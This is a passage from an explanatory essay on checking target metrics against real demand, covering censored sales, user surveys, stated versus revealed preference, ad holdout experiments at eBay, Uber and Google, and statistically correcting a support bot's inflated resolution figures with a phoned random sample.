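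This argument rests mostly on engineering experience. The main published support Jarmak cites for combining signals comes from software testing, where two search criteria together found failures that neither found alone. Jarmak also built a check that compares evaluation scores with whether code changes survive for 30 days, but it has never run on live data.

### Demand that leaves no record

Sales records omit demand that a shop doesn't have the stock to meet, which is called censored demand. Suppose software forecasts that a shop will sell 10 loaves of bread, so the shop stocks 10 and sells them all, but could have sold 16. The forecast looks perfectly accurate, and no bread is wasted. Software that learns from these sales will estimate demand at 10, because the total is the same as on a day when customers wanted exactly 10 loaves.

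The error can also grow. For example, demand at a shop might alternate between 16 loaves and 6, an average of 11, while the software sets the stock to the average of the last two days' sales. With 10 loaves on the shelf each day, the shop sells 10 and then 6, so the software cuts the stock to 8. The shop then sells 8 and 6, and the software cuts the stock to 7. The shop turns away more customers on each successive busy day, but the software appears to be improving because the gap between forecast and sales shrinks.

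The shop can estimate demand from when the shelf emptied. If it opens for eight hours and sells its tenth and last loaf after five, customers were buying two an hour, which suggests a demand of 16. This estimate assumes a steady rate and would be too high if most people buy bread in the morning. Customers who find no bread can also distort the figures for other products. If four of them buy rolls instead, the software records four more customers for rolls than it would have if there had been enough bread.

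Recommenders and support bots have the same problem. A recommender gets no clicks on videos it never shows, and a support bot has no ticket from someone who gave up before describing their fault. Collecting more of the same data doesn't fill these gaps. Someone has to check the shelf or ask the people who left.

### Comparing the main kinds of signal

The five kinds of signal below fail in different ways, which is the main reason to use more than one. The delays and costs are rough estimates and vary by business.

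| Signal | What it detects | What it misses | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random follow-up survey | Dissatisfaction that people don't act on | People who don't answer, and wants they won't admit to | Seconds to weeks | Little per question, but it interrupts people |
| Later behaviour: return, repeat contact, refund, cancellation | Problems serious enough to act on | Unhappy people who stay or have no alternative | Days to years | Low if the company can link its records |
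| Physical check, such as a shelf count | Empty shelves and false stock records | How many people wanted the item | Hours to days | Staff time on every visit |
| Blind expert judgement | Faults that users may not notice, such as wrong advice | What a particular user needed | Days to weeks | High per case |
| Behaviour outside the system | Demand that went elsewhere | The reason, and people who did nothing | Days to months | Buying or negotiating for data, and protecting privacy |

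Later behaviour is persuasive because acting on a problem takes effort, but measuring it too soon can mislead. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence around a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

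Behaviour shows what people want only if they are able to act on it. A bot that makes refunds hard to request will produce fewer refunds, and students who would have paid to have TikTok switched off across their campus were still using it. Outcomes also exist only for the cases that a system lets through. Jarmak points out that the survival of accepted code gives no information about rejected code, and a bank's repayment records likewise give none about the applicants it turned down. Repeat contacts can also be missed, because a customer who used the chat and then sent an email may appear as two resolved tickets unless the company links them.

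A physical count can correct a wrong stock record. If a thief takes the last three jars, the record still shows three in stock and no sales, which looks like a lack of demand. A count reveals the empty shelf, though it doesn't measure how many people wanted a jar. It should happen at a random time, because staff who know the schedule can fill the shelves first.

Expert judgement is independent only if the experts see neither the target metric nor which version of the system produced the answer. Jarmak adds that their sample must include ordinary cases. If they review only conversations flagged by an automated check, they will never find the failures that the check missed. When failures are rare, random sampling requires many reviews. If 20 in every 1,000 conversations go badly wrong, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them, and overlooking one changes the measured detection rate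 by 50 percentage points. Sampling suspicious cases more heavily helps, provided the team weights them back to their true share afterwards.

Experts and users may also disagree about what matters. Cunningham and colleagues note that a classifier built on third-party labels of harassment can miss the recipient's experience, which may depend on their history with the sender. But a patient may be delighted with medical advice that a doctor would recognise as dangerous.

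Behaviour outside the system can show whether people would be interested in something without the system promoting it. Facebook's quality measures for ranking have included the volume of organic traffic to a website and of search traffic to a page. A site with a large audience on Facebook and hardly any elsewhere may owe that audience to the ranking. This evidence is weaker for a platform as large as Facebook, because what people see there also affects what they search for. A shop's equivalent would be data on what its customers buy from competitors, which it seldom has.

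### Asking a random sample

Surveys have an advantage over the ratings and buttons that most services already have, because the company can choose at random whom to ask. On most platforms in the workshop, at most a few percent of people used controls such as "show less". Some people also report or block posts strategically, to reduce how many others see them. A random survey reaches people who would never press a button, and no one can submit many answers to it.

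Asking users how satisfied they are can also expose an accuracy measure that has little to do with their experience. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, compared nine recommenders that chat with users. The usual test checks whether a system's suggestions include the item that came up next in a recorded conversation. Scores on that test corresponded very poorly to how satisfied real users said they were. One likely reason is that more than 80% of the test cases in a widely used dataset accept only one item as correct, whereas someone looking for a film would usually be happy with any of several.

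Narrow survey questions work better than broad ones. Changes to ranking often shift answers about specific experiences, such as whether someone saw nudity or bullying, but seldom shift overall satisfaction enough to measure. Cunningham and colleagues put typical effects on well-being or polarisation below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the standard calculation, reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 answers on each side of a test, so a small company that finds no change in overall satisfaction learns very little from that result.

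Wording also changes the answers. People nearly always give a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube responded by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Several platforms have also tried different wordings until they found a question whose answers correlated with quality measures they already used. They can then use an innocuous question to justify demoting content for a more controversial reason. The answers still come from users, but they are no longer a fair test of the quality measure, because the team chose the question for its correlation with that measure.

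The biggest practical problem with surveys is that few people answer them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets people answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain with a single tap. The company attaches it to about 0.5% of video views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of those surveys, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. A huge platform can work with that, but a service with a million views a day would get fewer than 100 answers a day, enough to estimate a satisfaction rate of 70% only to within about nine percentage points either way.

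Smaller services with more engaged users may get no better response to surveys. POPROX is a research platform that has emailed personalised news from the Associated Press to volunteers since January 2025. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, its builders, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), say they especially wanted surveys because many subscribers read only the headlines, and clicks don't measure whether those readers are satisfied. They kept the weekly survey short and measured each topic with a single question. Engagement with the survey was still "very low", though they give no rate, and they are considering incentives.

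A low response rate matters most when unhappy people reply at a different rate from everyone else. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 viewers are content and 2,000 are unhappy. If 1% of the content viewers and 4% of the unhappy ones answer a survey, each group gives 80 answers, so half the answers come from unhappy viewers even though they make up only a fifth of the audience. If the team knew these response rates, it could recover the true figures by counting each content answer 100 times and each unhappy answer 25 times. In practice, it has to use other information, such as past activity, to predict who will respond.

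*USM* (2024) describes a recommender that makes this kind of correction using a model of who submits surveys. Among the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of a reply, the correction raised the accuracy of its satisfaction predictions from 0.71 to 0.855, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. However, that test can use only people who replied. If anger makes people close the survey and nothing else in their records reveals it, reweighting cannot correct for it. Kuaishou's design has a similar gap because the survey appears only after at least seven seconds or half the video, so viewers who swipe away in disgust after two seconds never see it.

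Companies increasingly train recommenders on survey answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used models that predict survey responses, although one reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predictions and actual answers. Li and colleagues added the questionnaire data to Kuaishou's ranking model and ran a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the service. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction from a similar change. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta asked users, "How well does this video match your interests?"

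These changes may well have improved the feeds, but the better survey scores are no longer independent evidence of it, because the systems were searching for videos that earn good answers. Kuaishou's retention measure is a more independent check, and it rose by only 0.04%. A week is also a short period for measuring retention, as the YouTube example showed.

A follow-up, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), reports further gains over the questionnaire-trained model and concludes that the new method brings ranking closer to true satisfaction. The "satisfaction metrics" in its live test were retention, time spent, views, likes, follows, shares and comments. Apart from retention, these are the kinds of behaviour that the questionnaires were supposed to check.

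### What people say and what they do

Using surveys as a check assumes that what people say about their wants is worth something when their behaviour disagrees. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an impulsive self and a forward-looking self share control of a session, gives a precise reason why it might be. The forward-looking self wants a certain number of items and then gets nothing from any more, but the person can't leave while the impulsive self keeps reaching for the next one. On average,

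wanted items = 1 / (1 − q)

extra items = p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) × wanted items − W × extra items

After each item, the forward-looking self still wants another with probability q. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p. A wanted item is worth v on average, and whatever else the person could have done in the time it takes is worth W. The table compares two changes to a feed, using v = 2 and W = 1.

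| Feed | q | p | Wanted items | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Content stays interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Content is harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from six items to nine, but one nearly doubles the benefit to the user and the other removes most of it. If p rose above five-sixths, the visit would do more harm than good and the person would stop coming. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero.

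A survey can separate the two cases even if few people answer. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they were with a session and checking whether satisfaction is higher after longer sessions. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. A survey can also ask how long people want to spend and compare that with how long they do. The difference is useful for diagnosis but would make a poor target, since people who never visit the platform also spend no more time on it than they want.

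Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than stated preferences. Milli and colleagues explain that stated preferences may fail to predict what people do, and that respondents may give the answers they think a researcher expects. Someone may ask for long documentaries because they want to be, or to seem, the kind of person who watches them. Answering a question also takes much less time than watching a film, so a service that took such answers at face value could fill its front page with films that few people watch.

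Survey respondents may be embarrassed to admit that a post made them angry. Survey designers can partly address this by asking whether the post would make "people" angry instead. Participants at the workshop often found significant differences between answers to the two questions. But the indirect question also requires a guess about other people, so a difference doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth.

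Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, described earlier, tested whether the two kinds of preference differ. A browser extension collected each participant's engagement-ranked tweets while hiding them from view, and the survey then mixed them with the chronological ones in random order. The signal was unusually independent of Twitter, which did not write the question, choose the sample or hold the answers. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, but rated the political ones among them lower.

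Respondents mostly rejected attacks on their own side, which suggests that their answers were at least partly candid, since people trying to look respectable might be expected to reject all partisan hostility. This isn't conclusive, because contempt for political opponents can be respectable among one's friends. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users as a whole, and the audit covered about twenty tweets per person at a single time.

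Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the same platform, by then called X. They asked 715 US users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, rather than about posts, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' stated values correlated positively with the values in posts from accounts they chose to follow (average rank correlation 0.30), but negatively with the values that X's ranking amplified (−0.15). The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

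Following an account is also behaviour, and in this study it agreed with people's stated values, as did likes and reposts. Replies were close to neutral for Republicans and slightly opposed to stated values for Democrats, perhaps because people reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this weighting leads the ranking to show people content they object to, but they haven't tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 participants.

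These results make the choice between stated and revealed preference less stark. People's stated preferences agreed fairly well with what they did deliberately and less well with what they did in reaction to a post. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues makes a similar distinction, because the forward-looking self decides whether to open the app. If sessions grow longer while fewer people choose to visit, behaviour alone gives a team reason for concern. A team that distrusts surveys can therefore give deliberate acts, such as coming back, subscribing or unfollowing, more weight than scrolling.

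## Switching the system off for some people to see what demand it serves

Surveys and repeat calls can show that people are unhappy, but they seldom show how much of an outcome a system caused. A shop's ad software may report thousands of sales to satisfied customers, most of whom might have bought the same things without an ad. The most direct way to find out is to withhold the ads from a random group and count what that group buys.

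### Credited sales and incremental sales

Ad systems usually credit a sale to an ad if the buyer clicked on the ad shortly beforehand. Suppose a shop splits its customers at random into two equal groups and shows ads only to the first. Over a month the treated group makes 1,000 purchases, each after a click on an ad, so the system reports 1,000 sales. The holdout group makes 950. Apart from chance, the groups differ only in the ads, so the holdout shows what the treated group would have bought anyway. The incremental effect is

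1,000 − 950 = 50 sales

If the ads cost $5,000 and each sale earns $20 before advertising costs, the ads appear to make a profit of $15,000 based on the credited sales. In fact they brought in only an extra $1,000 before those costs, so the shop lost $4,000 on them.

Automated bidding can make this worse. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes a common method in which software scales a standard bid by how likely the person is to buy after clicking. Suppose the standard bid is $1 and the average chance of buying is 5%. A regular customer with a 20% chance gets a bid of $4, and a stranger with a 3% chance gets a bid of 60 cents. But if the regular would have bought 19% of the time without the ad and the stranger only 1%, the ad adds one percentage point for the regular and two for the stranger. A shop that pays what it bids then spends $400 per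 incremental sale on regulars and $30 on strangers. The software bids more for regulars because its target metric counts sales that would have happened anyway the same as sales the ad caused.

*How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless*, a blog post, repeats a story about a pizzeria that hires three teenagers to hand out coupons. One of them appears to bring in far more customers than the others, but he hands out his coupons in the pizzeria's waiting area, to people who were already going to buy. An automated ad bidder that optimises for credited sales will also target people who would have bought anyway, even if nobody intends it to.

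A holdout shows whether the system caused an outcome, but not whether people wanted it. The Bing bug, for example, did cause more queries. Similarly, an ad that pushes people into purchases they regret produces incremental sales, so the shop should also compare returns and later visits between the two groups.

### The eBay experiments

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report a series of tests they ran at eBay, which was then bidding on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations. The first test began in March 2012, when eBay stopped buying ads on Yahoo! and Microsoft's search engine for searches that included the word "eBay" but kept buying them on Google.

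Clicks from Microsoft's search engine to eBay then fell by 5.6%, but much of that was seasonal, because traffic from Google was falling too. After adjusting for this, Blake and colleagues estimated the loss at 0.5%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. People who had typed "eBay" clicked on the free link to eBay instead of the paid one. A similar test on Google that July, with no comparison group, also showed a small drop, of 3%.

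People who search for "used gibson les paul" may not be looking for eBay, so ads for such searches had a better chance of bringing in new business. To test them, eBay divided the United States into 210 media regions and switched off all ads of this kind in 68 of them for 60 days. To choose the 68, the researchers drew 133 candidate regions at random, split them into two groups whose past sales had moved together, and tossed a coin to decide which group would lose its ads (*Supplement* to the published version, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015).

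In those regions, the sales that eBay credited to ads (purchases within 24 hours of an ad click) fell by more than 72%, but total sales hardly changed. Blake and colleagues estimate that the ads added 0.66% to sales, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

The table compares the return on ad spending from this experiment with estimates from the methods companies usually use. A return of 0% means the ads earned back exactly what they cost.

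| Method | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional: relate sales to ad spending | 4,173% | 4,139% to 4,205% |
| Conventional, allowing for region and date | 1,632% | 697% to 2,265% |
| Experiment | −63% | −124% to −3% |

The conventional estimates are so high because ad spending follows demand. When more people want to shop, more of them search, click on ads and buy, so spending and sales rise together even if the ads do nothing. The first interval is also very narrow, which could easily give a manager false confidence, because it allows for chance variation but not for this bias.

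The experimental interval for the return on ad spending excludes zero, even though the interval for the effect on sales includes it. The calculation uses US revenue of $2,881 million and ad spending of $51 million, so the ads had to raise revenue by about 1.8% to cover their cost. The estimated increase was 0.66%, and the top of its interval was about 1.7%. The data therefore can't show that the ads raised sales, but they do suggest that any increase was too small to cover the cost of the ads.

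That conclusion depends on the spending figure, which comes from public reports because eBay's accounts were confidential. If eBay had spent half the reported amount, the estimated return would be about −26% and the interval would include substantial profits. The spending figure doesn't affect the finding that sales barely changed.

A team that counted clicks instead of purchases would also have concluded that the ads worked, because more than half of the lost ad clicks were not replaced by clicks on free search results. According to Blake and colleagues, Google's studies had found that about 89% of ad clicks were incremental. But shoppers often go back and forth between a search engine and eBay several times before buying, and they bought nearly as much with fewer clicks.

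The ads did increase the number of new users, as well as purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. They had no detectable effect on people who had bought three times or more, yet those people accounted for most of the spending. This pattern makes sense if search ads work by telling people that a shop has what they want. A new shop that nobody has heard of might therefore lose most of its customers if it turned off its ads, and even for eBay the experiment measured only short-term returns.

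### What happened at Uber

The evidence for Uber's ad shutdown is weaker than for eBay's, though the two stories are often told together. In early 2017, Uber's ads kept appearing on Breitbart, a far-right news site, even though the company had told its ad networks not to advertise there. Kevin Frisch, who was responsible for recruiting riders and drivers, began switching off the networks involved. According to Frisch's account in Daily Maverick (2021), this cut 10% of a $150 million annual budget for attracting riders, and sign-ups did not fall. On the podcast *Marketing Today*, Frisch said that Uber later turned off $100 million of the $150 million and "basically saw no change" in the number of rider app installs.

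Uber's claims in court are similar but not identical. Quartz's *Uber's organic user growth is even better than it thought* describes the company's 2017 complaint against Fetch, an agency that placed its mobile ads. Uber said it had paid Fetch $82.5 million between the start of 2016 and March 2017, then suspended the whole campaign and saw no drop in total installs. Installs credited to ads fell, and "organic" installs (those not credited to any ad) rose by almost as much. AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* reports the same claim from a 2019 complaint against five ad networks.

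Fetch called Uber's claims unsubstantiated and, as PYMNTS reported, sued for more than $19.7 million in unpaid invoices. YouAppi, one of the five networks, said in a 2020 court filing that Uber's claims against Fetch ended in a settlement. In a separate case against the ad network Phunware, the court struck out Phunware's pleadings. Uber's law firm, Reed Smith (2021), attributes this to the destruction of evidence. Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release* (2020) then provided for payments of $6 million to Uber, while both companies denied wrongdoing. The Fetch and Phunware cases therefore ended without a trial on whether the ads had brought in riders.

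Uber also had no holdout. It compared installs before and after the shutdown, the method that overstated eBay's lost clicks about tenfold, and here the error could go either way. A campaign urging people to delete the app began in late January 2017. If installs were recovering from that by March, the recovery could have hidden a loss caused by turning off the ads. The matching rise in organic installs is not separate evidence, because when credited installs fall and the total stays the same, the rest must rise by the same amount. Still, if the ads were bringing in most of the riders credited to them, it is hard to explain why the total barely moved after such a large cut.

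Wytlabs' *How Uber’s advertising team combated ad fraud amid period of protest* quotes Frisch as saying that Uber paid only when a new rider took a real trip and paid with a real credit card. Some networks could meet this condition, which seems close to real demand, by registering clicks on thousands of phones and waiting for the owners to install Uber on their own. A metric based on real purchases still fails if it counts purchases that would have happened anyway.

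A year later, spending and sign-ups at Uber again stopped moving together. Sundar, who led its analytics for rider advertising in the US and Canada, recalls that sign-ups rose in early 2018 while spending stayed flat, then fell for weeks although nobody had changed anything. Uber eventually wound down its Facebook ads for riders in those countries and saved $35 million a year.

### Harm that short tests miss

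The eBay and Uber cases concern benefits that a system only appears to produce. A holdout can also reveal harm, if it lasts long enough for people to change their behaviour.

Suppose a search engine raises the number of ads per page from two to three. The third ad is less relevant, so the share of ads that people click falls from 5% to 4%. Clicks per 100 searches rise from 10 to 12, so a one-week test shows a 20% gain. Over three months, though, people learn that the ads are often useless, and the share they click falls to 3%. Clicks per 100 searches drop to 9, below the original 10.

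*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this kind of learning. One method was to end the test by showing both groups the same ads again, so that any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had seen before. Running the test for longer was not enough, because the immediate effect of a change also varies with the season and with other updates, and those variations can be larger than the slow effect of learning.

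This gives no answer until the test ends, which may take months, so the Google team added a second comparison. One group of browsers saw the changed ads every day. Each day the team also showed the changed ads to a fresh random group of browsers that normally saw the old version. In the invented example, both groups see three ads today, but the first group clicks on 3% of them and the fresh group on 4%. The one-percentage-point difference is the effect of experience.

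Across ten different changes, people's willingness to click drifted for weeks before settling at a new level. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. The post gives no revenue figures, and its authors worked on Google's search ads, but a company that earns most of its money from ads has little reason to invent evidence for showing fewer.

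Other services have found similar harm. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments covering 10 million people and found that people avoided Yahoo's front page after it showed them intrusive ads. But more ads are not always worse. Sahni and Zhang (2020) studied 3.3 million users of a search engine and found that, at the margin, users preferred the higher of two levels of advertising. People who are looking for something to buy may find an ad useful, so a team has to test its own service.

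The Google team also built a model that predicts long-term effects from measures of ad quality available within days, and used it in the score the company uses to judge new experiments. The model had very few data points because each one came from a study lasting about three months. Since Google uses the predictions to help decide which changes to keep, it needs to keep checking them against long studies.

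### Automated ad platforms

On today's ad platforms, software chooses who sees an ad, sets the bid and reports the resulting sales. An advertiser without a holdout might compare people who saw the ad with similar people who didn't, but the platform has data the advertiser lacks. Two people of the same age in the same town may look alike in the advertiser's data, but the platform showed the ad to only one of them because she had spent the evening comparing sofas.

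The economist Brett Gordon and colleagues tested such comparisons against large randomised experiments at Facebook. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) cites Facebook experiments as evidence that results without randomisation can differ substantially from experimental ones. It also notes that experiments are too costly, slow and noisy for companies to run one for every decision. It proposes that companies keep using credited sales from day to day but calibrate them with occasional experiments.

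In the simplest version, a platform might report 10,000 new users in a month, of whom an experiment finds that 3,000 were incremental, so the company multiplies the platform's daily figures by 0.3. This works until the bidder's behaviour changes. If the bidder finds 2,000 more people who were about to sign up anyway, credited users rise to 12,000 and the calibrated figure rises to 3,600, although the true number is still 3,000. The company therefore needs to repeat the experiment more often when the bidder optimises harder for credited users.

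*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) proposes making experiments routine. Whenever a company sends a customer list to an ad platform, it would randomly leave some people out. Every campaign would then have a holdout group, and the accumulated results can train a model that predicts the effect of ads on each person. This extends a 2023 method by Gordon and colleagues that used campaigns with experiments to predict the effects of campaigns without them. The comparison also counts all sales of a product, including those that a brand's ads lead to at other retailers, which the brand would otherwise miss.

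A bidder could then aim for predicted incremental sales instead of credited ones. This would be a better target and should move spending from the regulars to the strangers in the earlier example. But nobody can observe the ad's effect on an individual, because the same person can't both see and not see it, so prediction errors show up only in group averages. Picking the highest predictions also favours overestimates, as in any regressional failure. The company should therefore keep some holdouts out of the model's training data. It can also split people at random between the old bidder, the new one and no ads, with the same budget per person for both bidders, and compare total sales.

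*Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (2026) addresses another difficulty, missing data. If privacy settings hide 30% of purchases in both groups, 1,000 and 950 sales become 700 and 665, and the 50 incremental sales look like 35. The percentage effect remains correct. If the settings hide a larger share of purchases in one group than in the other, the percentage is wrong too.

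### Choosing the size, length and unit of a test

The invented shop with 50 incremental sales has a problem, because its groups are too small. When purchases are rare and independent of each other, the standard error of the difference is about the square root of all the purchases in both groups:

√(1,000 + 950) ≈ 44

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 37 fewer sales to 137 more, so the ads may have had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, the shop would need about six times as many sales. If one person in a hundred buys, that means roughly 600,000 people in each group.

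Companies often prefer a small holdout because each person in it may be a lost sale, but the size of the smaller group limits the test's precision. A test that holds out 10% of people needs about 2.8 times as many people in total as an even split to be equally precise.

Before running a test, it is best to work out the smallest effect that would change the decision. At eBay, the ads had to add about 1.8% to revenue to break even, and the regional test could reliably detect an effect of about 1.5%, so the test was just large enough. A later test in Germany, which covered only 16 states, found no benefit from ads on searches for "eBay", but it could reliably detect only effects of about 3% or more. Gwern, who runs a website of essays, decided before testing banner ads that they would be worthwhile only if they reduced traffic by less than about 3%. The estimated loss was 9.7%.

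The shop should keep counting purchases for a while after the test ads stop, because some ads only bring purchases forward. The group that sees these ads buys more this month and less the next, so if the shop stops counting after a month, it will mistake the shift for a gain.

The unit of randomisation is whatever the team assigns to one group or the other. The right unit depends on how the system's effects spread.

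| Unit | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Person or browser | Changes that each person experiences separately | Someone with two devices may end up in both groups |
| Region or shop | Regional ads, stock ordering, local prices | There are few units, and people travel between them |
| Block of time | Changes that affect everyone at once | Effects carry over into the next block |

Gwern randomly turned ads on or off in two-day blocks over 288 days. Randomising by visit would have missed an important effect, because a reader put off by ads may stop sharing links, which reduces visits from people in both groups. The block design had low statistical power, because traffic on one day closely resembles traffic on the day before. It also misses the loss of readers who leave for good on a day with ads, since they are absent on the days without ads too.

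Whatever the unit, the team has to compare everyone it assigned to each group. Leaving out people in the treated group who never saw an ad brings back the bias that randomisation removed, because the platform chose who saw one. A better way to reduce the noise is to record who in the holdout would have seen the ad, and compare them with the people in the treated group who did.

### When holdouts mislead or can't be used

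Holdouts are misleading when one group affects the other. Suppose the shop has only 1,950 items in stock. Without ads, each group would buy 975. The ads lead the treated group to buy 1,000, which leaves 950 for the holdout. The difference is again 50, but the ads haven't increased total sales. Similarly, Blake and colleagues left auctions out of their main analysis because people from regions with and without ads could bid against each other for the same item. Assigning whole shops with separate stock to each group would solve the problem in this example.

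Interference can also hide an effect. On average, the TikTok users surveyed at US colleges wanted money to give up the app by themselves but would have paid to have it switched off across campus. Measuring that benefit would require switching the app off for whole campuses, because a holdout of individual students would miss it.

Another danger is ending the test early. A holdout looks expensive while it runs because the system's own figures suggest that the company is giving up sales. Someone who checks the results every day and stops when they look good will often stop when the good result is due to chance. Even without that problem, stopping after a week in the search-engine example would make a 10% loss look like a 20% gain. It helps to fix the end date in advance and to keep a small group without the change after everyone else has received it.

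Some services are too important to withhold. A hospital can't refuse to answer a random tenth of its emergency calls to find out whether its triage software helps. It could instead have trained staff handle those calls without the software, if that is known to be safe. This measures how much the software adds to what staff can do, which is usually what the hospital needs to know. When a service doesn't yet have room for everyone, choosing at random who gets it first can be fair as well as informative. A city that can set up its benefits assistant in only a few offices each month could choose the order at random and compare offices that have it with those still waiting. That comparison ends once the last office has the assistant, so it can't detect harm that takes longer to appear.

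## Comparing the metric with the demand signal

A target metric usually covers every case, but its errors may all be in the same direction. A good demand signal, such as a phone survey asking customers whether their problem went away, is more reliable but too expensive to collect for more than a few hundred people. A standard statistical method combines the two and also estimates the gap between them.

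### Correcting a metric with a small sample

Suppose a support bot handles 10,000 contacts in a week and marks 82% of them resolved. The company picks 400 of the 10,000 at random, and an outside team phones the customers. Assume for now that everyone answers. The team finds that the bot marked 80 contacts resolved when the problem remained, and 8 unresolved when the problem was gone. It labelled the other 312 correctly.

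Score a contact 1 if the customer was served and 0 if not, and score the bot's label in the same way. The error is the customer's answer minus the bot's label, so it is −1 for the 80 customers, +1 for the 8 and 0 for the rest. The average error is

(8 − 80) / 400 = −0.18

The bot's figure is about 18 points too high, and the corrected estimate is that 82 − 18 = 64% of customers were served. In general,

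estimate = average metric over all cases + average of (demand signal − metric) over the sample

The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in this estimate, depends only on how much the bot's errors vary:

√(variance of the errors / sample size) = √((0.22 − 0.18²) / 400) ≈ 0.022

Here 0.22 is the share of labels that were wrong. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 60% to 68%. The 82% adds no sampling error because it covers all 10,000 contacts.

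Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Survey statisticians have known it as the difference estimator since the 1970s, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two formulas for an average are identical. According to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), researchers working on missing data arrived at the same idea independently. If the sample is random, the estimate is right on average however bad the metric is, so the company doesn't have to trust the bot's labels or know how the bot produces them.

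If a metric's errors vary more than the customers' answers do, adding the metric in full makes the estimate less precise than the phone calls alone. Giving the metric a suitable weight between 0 and 1 fixes this. The best weight is the covariance of the answers and the labels divided by the variance of the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable weight guarantees an estimate at least as precise as the sample alone.

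In this example, the standard error is 2.4 points with the calls alone, 2.2 with the bot's labels at full weight, and 2.1 at the best weight, about 0.65. At that weight, 400 calls give the same precision as about 545 calls without the labels. The labels save some calls, but the comparison is useful here mainly because it measures the gap.

### A quarter later

Three months later, the bot marks 88% of contacts as resolved. In a new random sample of 400 contacts, it wrongly marked 104 as resolved and 4 as unresolved.

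| | First week | A quarter later | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot marks resolved | 82% | 88% | +6 |
| Gap | 18 points | 25 points | +7 (0.8 to 13.2) |
| Customers served | 64% | 63% | −1 (−7.2 to 5.2) |

The gap has widened, so the 6-point rise in the metric does not reflect an equal improvement in service. The upper end of the interval for customers served is 5.2, just below what the bot's figures imply. The company should stop reporting the rise as a success and has good reason to look for a cause.

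The company can't conclude that customers are worse off, because the true change could be anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 points, it would need about 1,240 calls each time, and to detect a change of 1 point it would need about 31,000. The 400 calls are too few to show that service has held steady, though a manager who hears "no significant change in customers served" may take it to mean that.

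The evidence for a wider gap is not overwhelming either, since its interval nearly includes zero. A company that ran this comparison on forty bots whose gaps had not changed would expect about one result this extreme by chance. Another 400 calls next quarter would help settle whether the gap has widened.

Each period needs its own correction. If the company had saved money by reusing the old one, it would have subtracted 18 points from 88% and reported that 70% of customers were served, up from 64%. Pooling the two samples is no better. The pooled correction is −21.5 points, which gives 60.5% and 66.5%, again an improvement of 6 points.

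Mozer shows that when the metric's average error differs between the two arms of an experiment, a single correction pooled across both arms cancels out of the comparison and leaves the whole difference in errors as bias, however large the sample. A company that tests a new version of its bot should therefore phone customers from both groups and correct each group separately. Mozer also warns that providers often change language models without notice, so a correction measured on one version may not fit the next.

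### When customers don't answer

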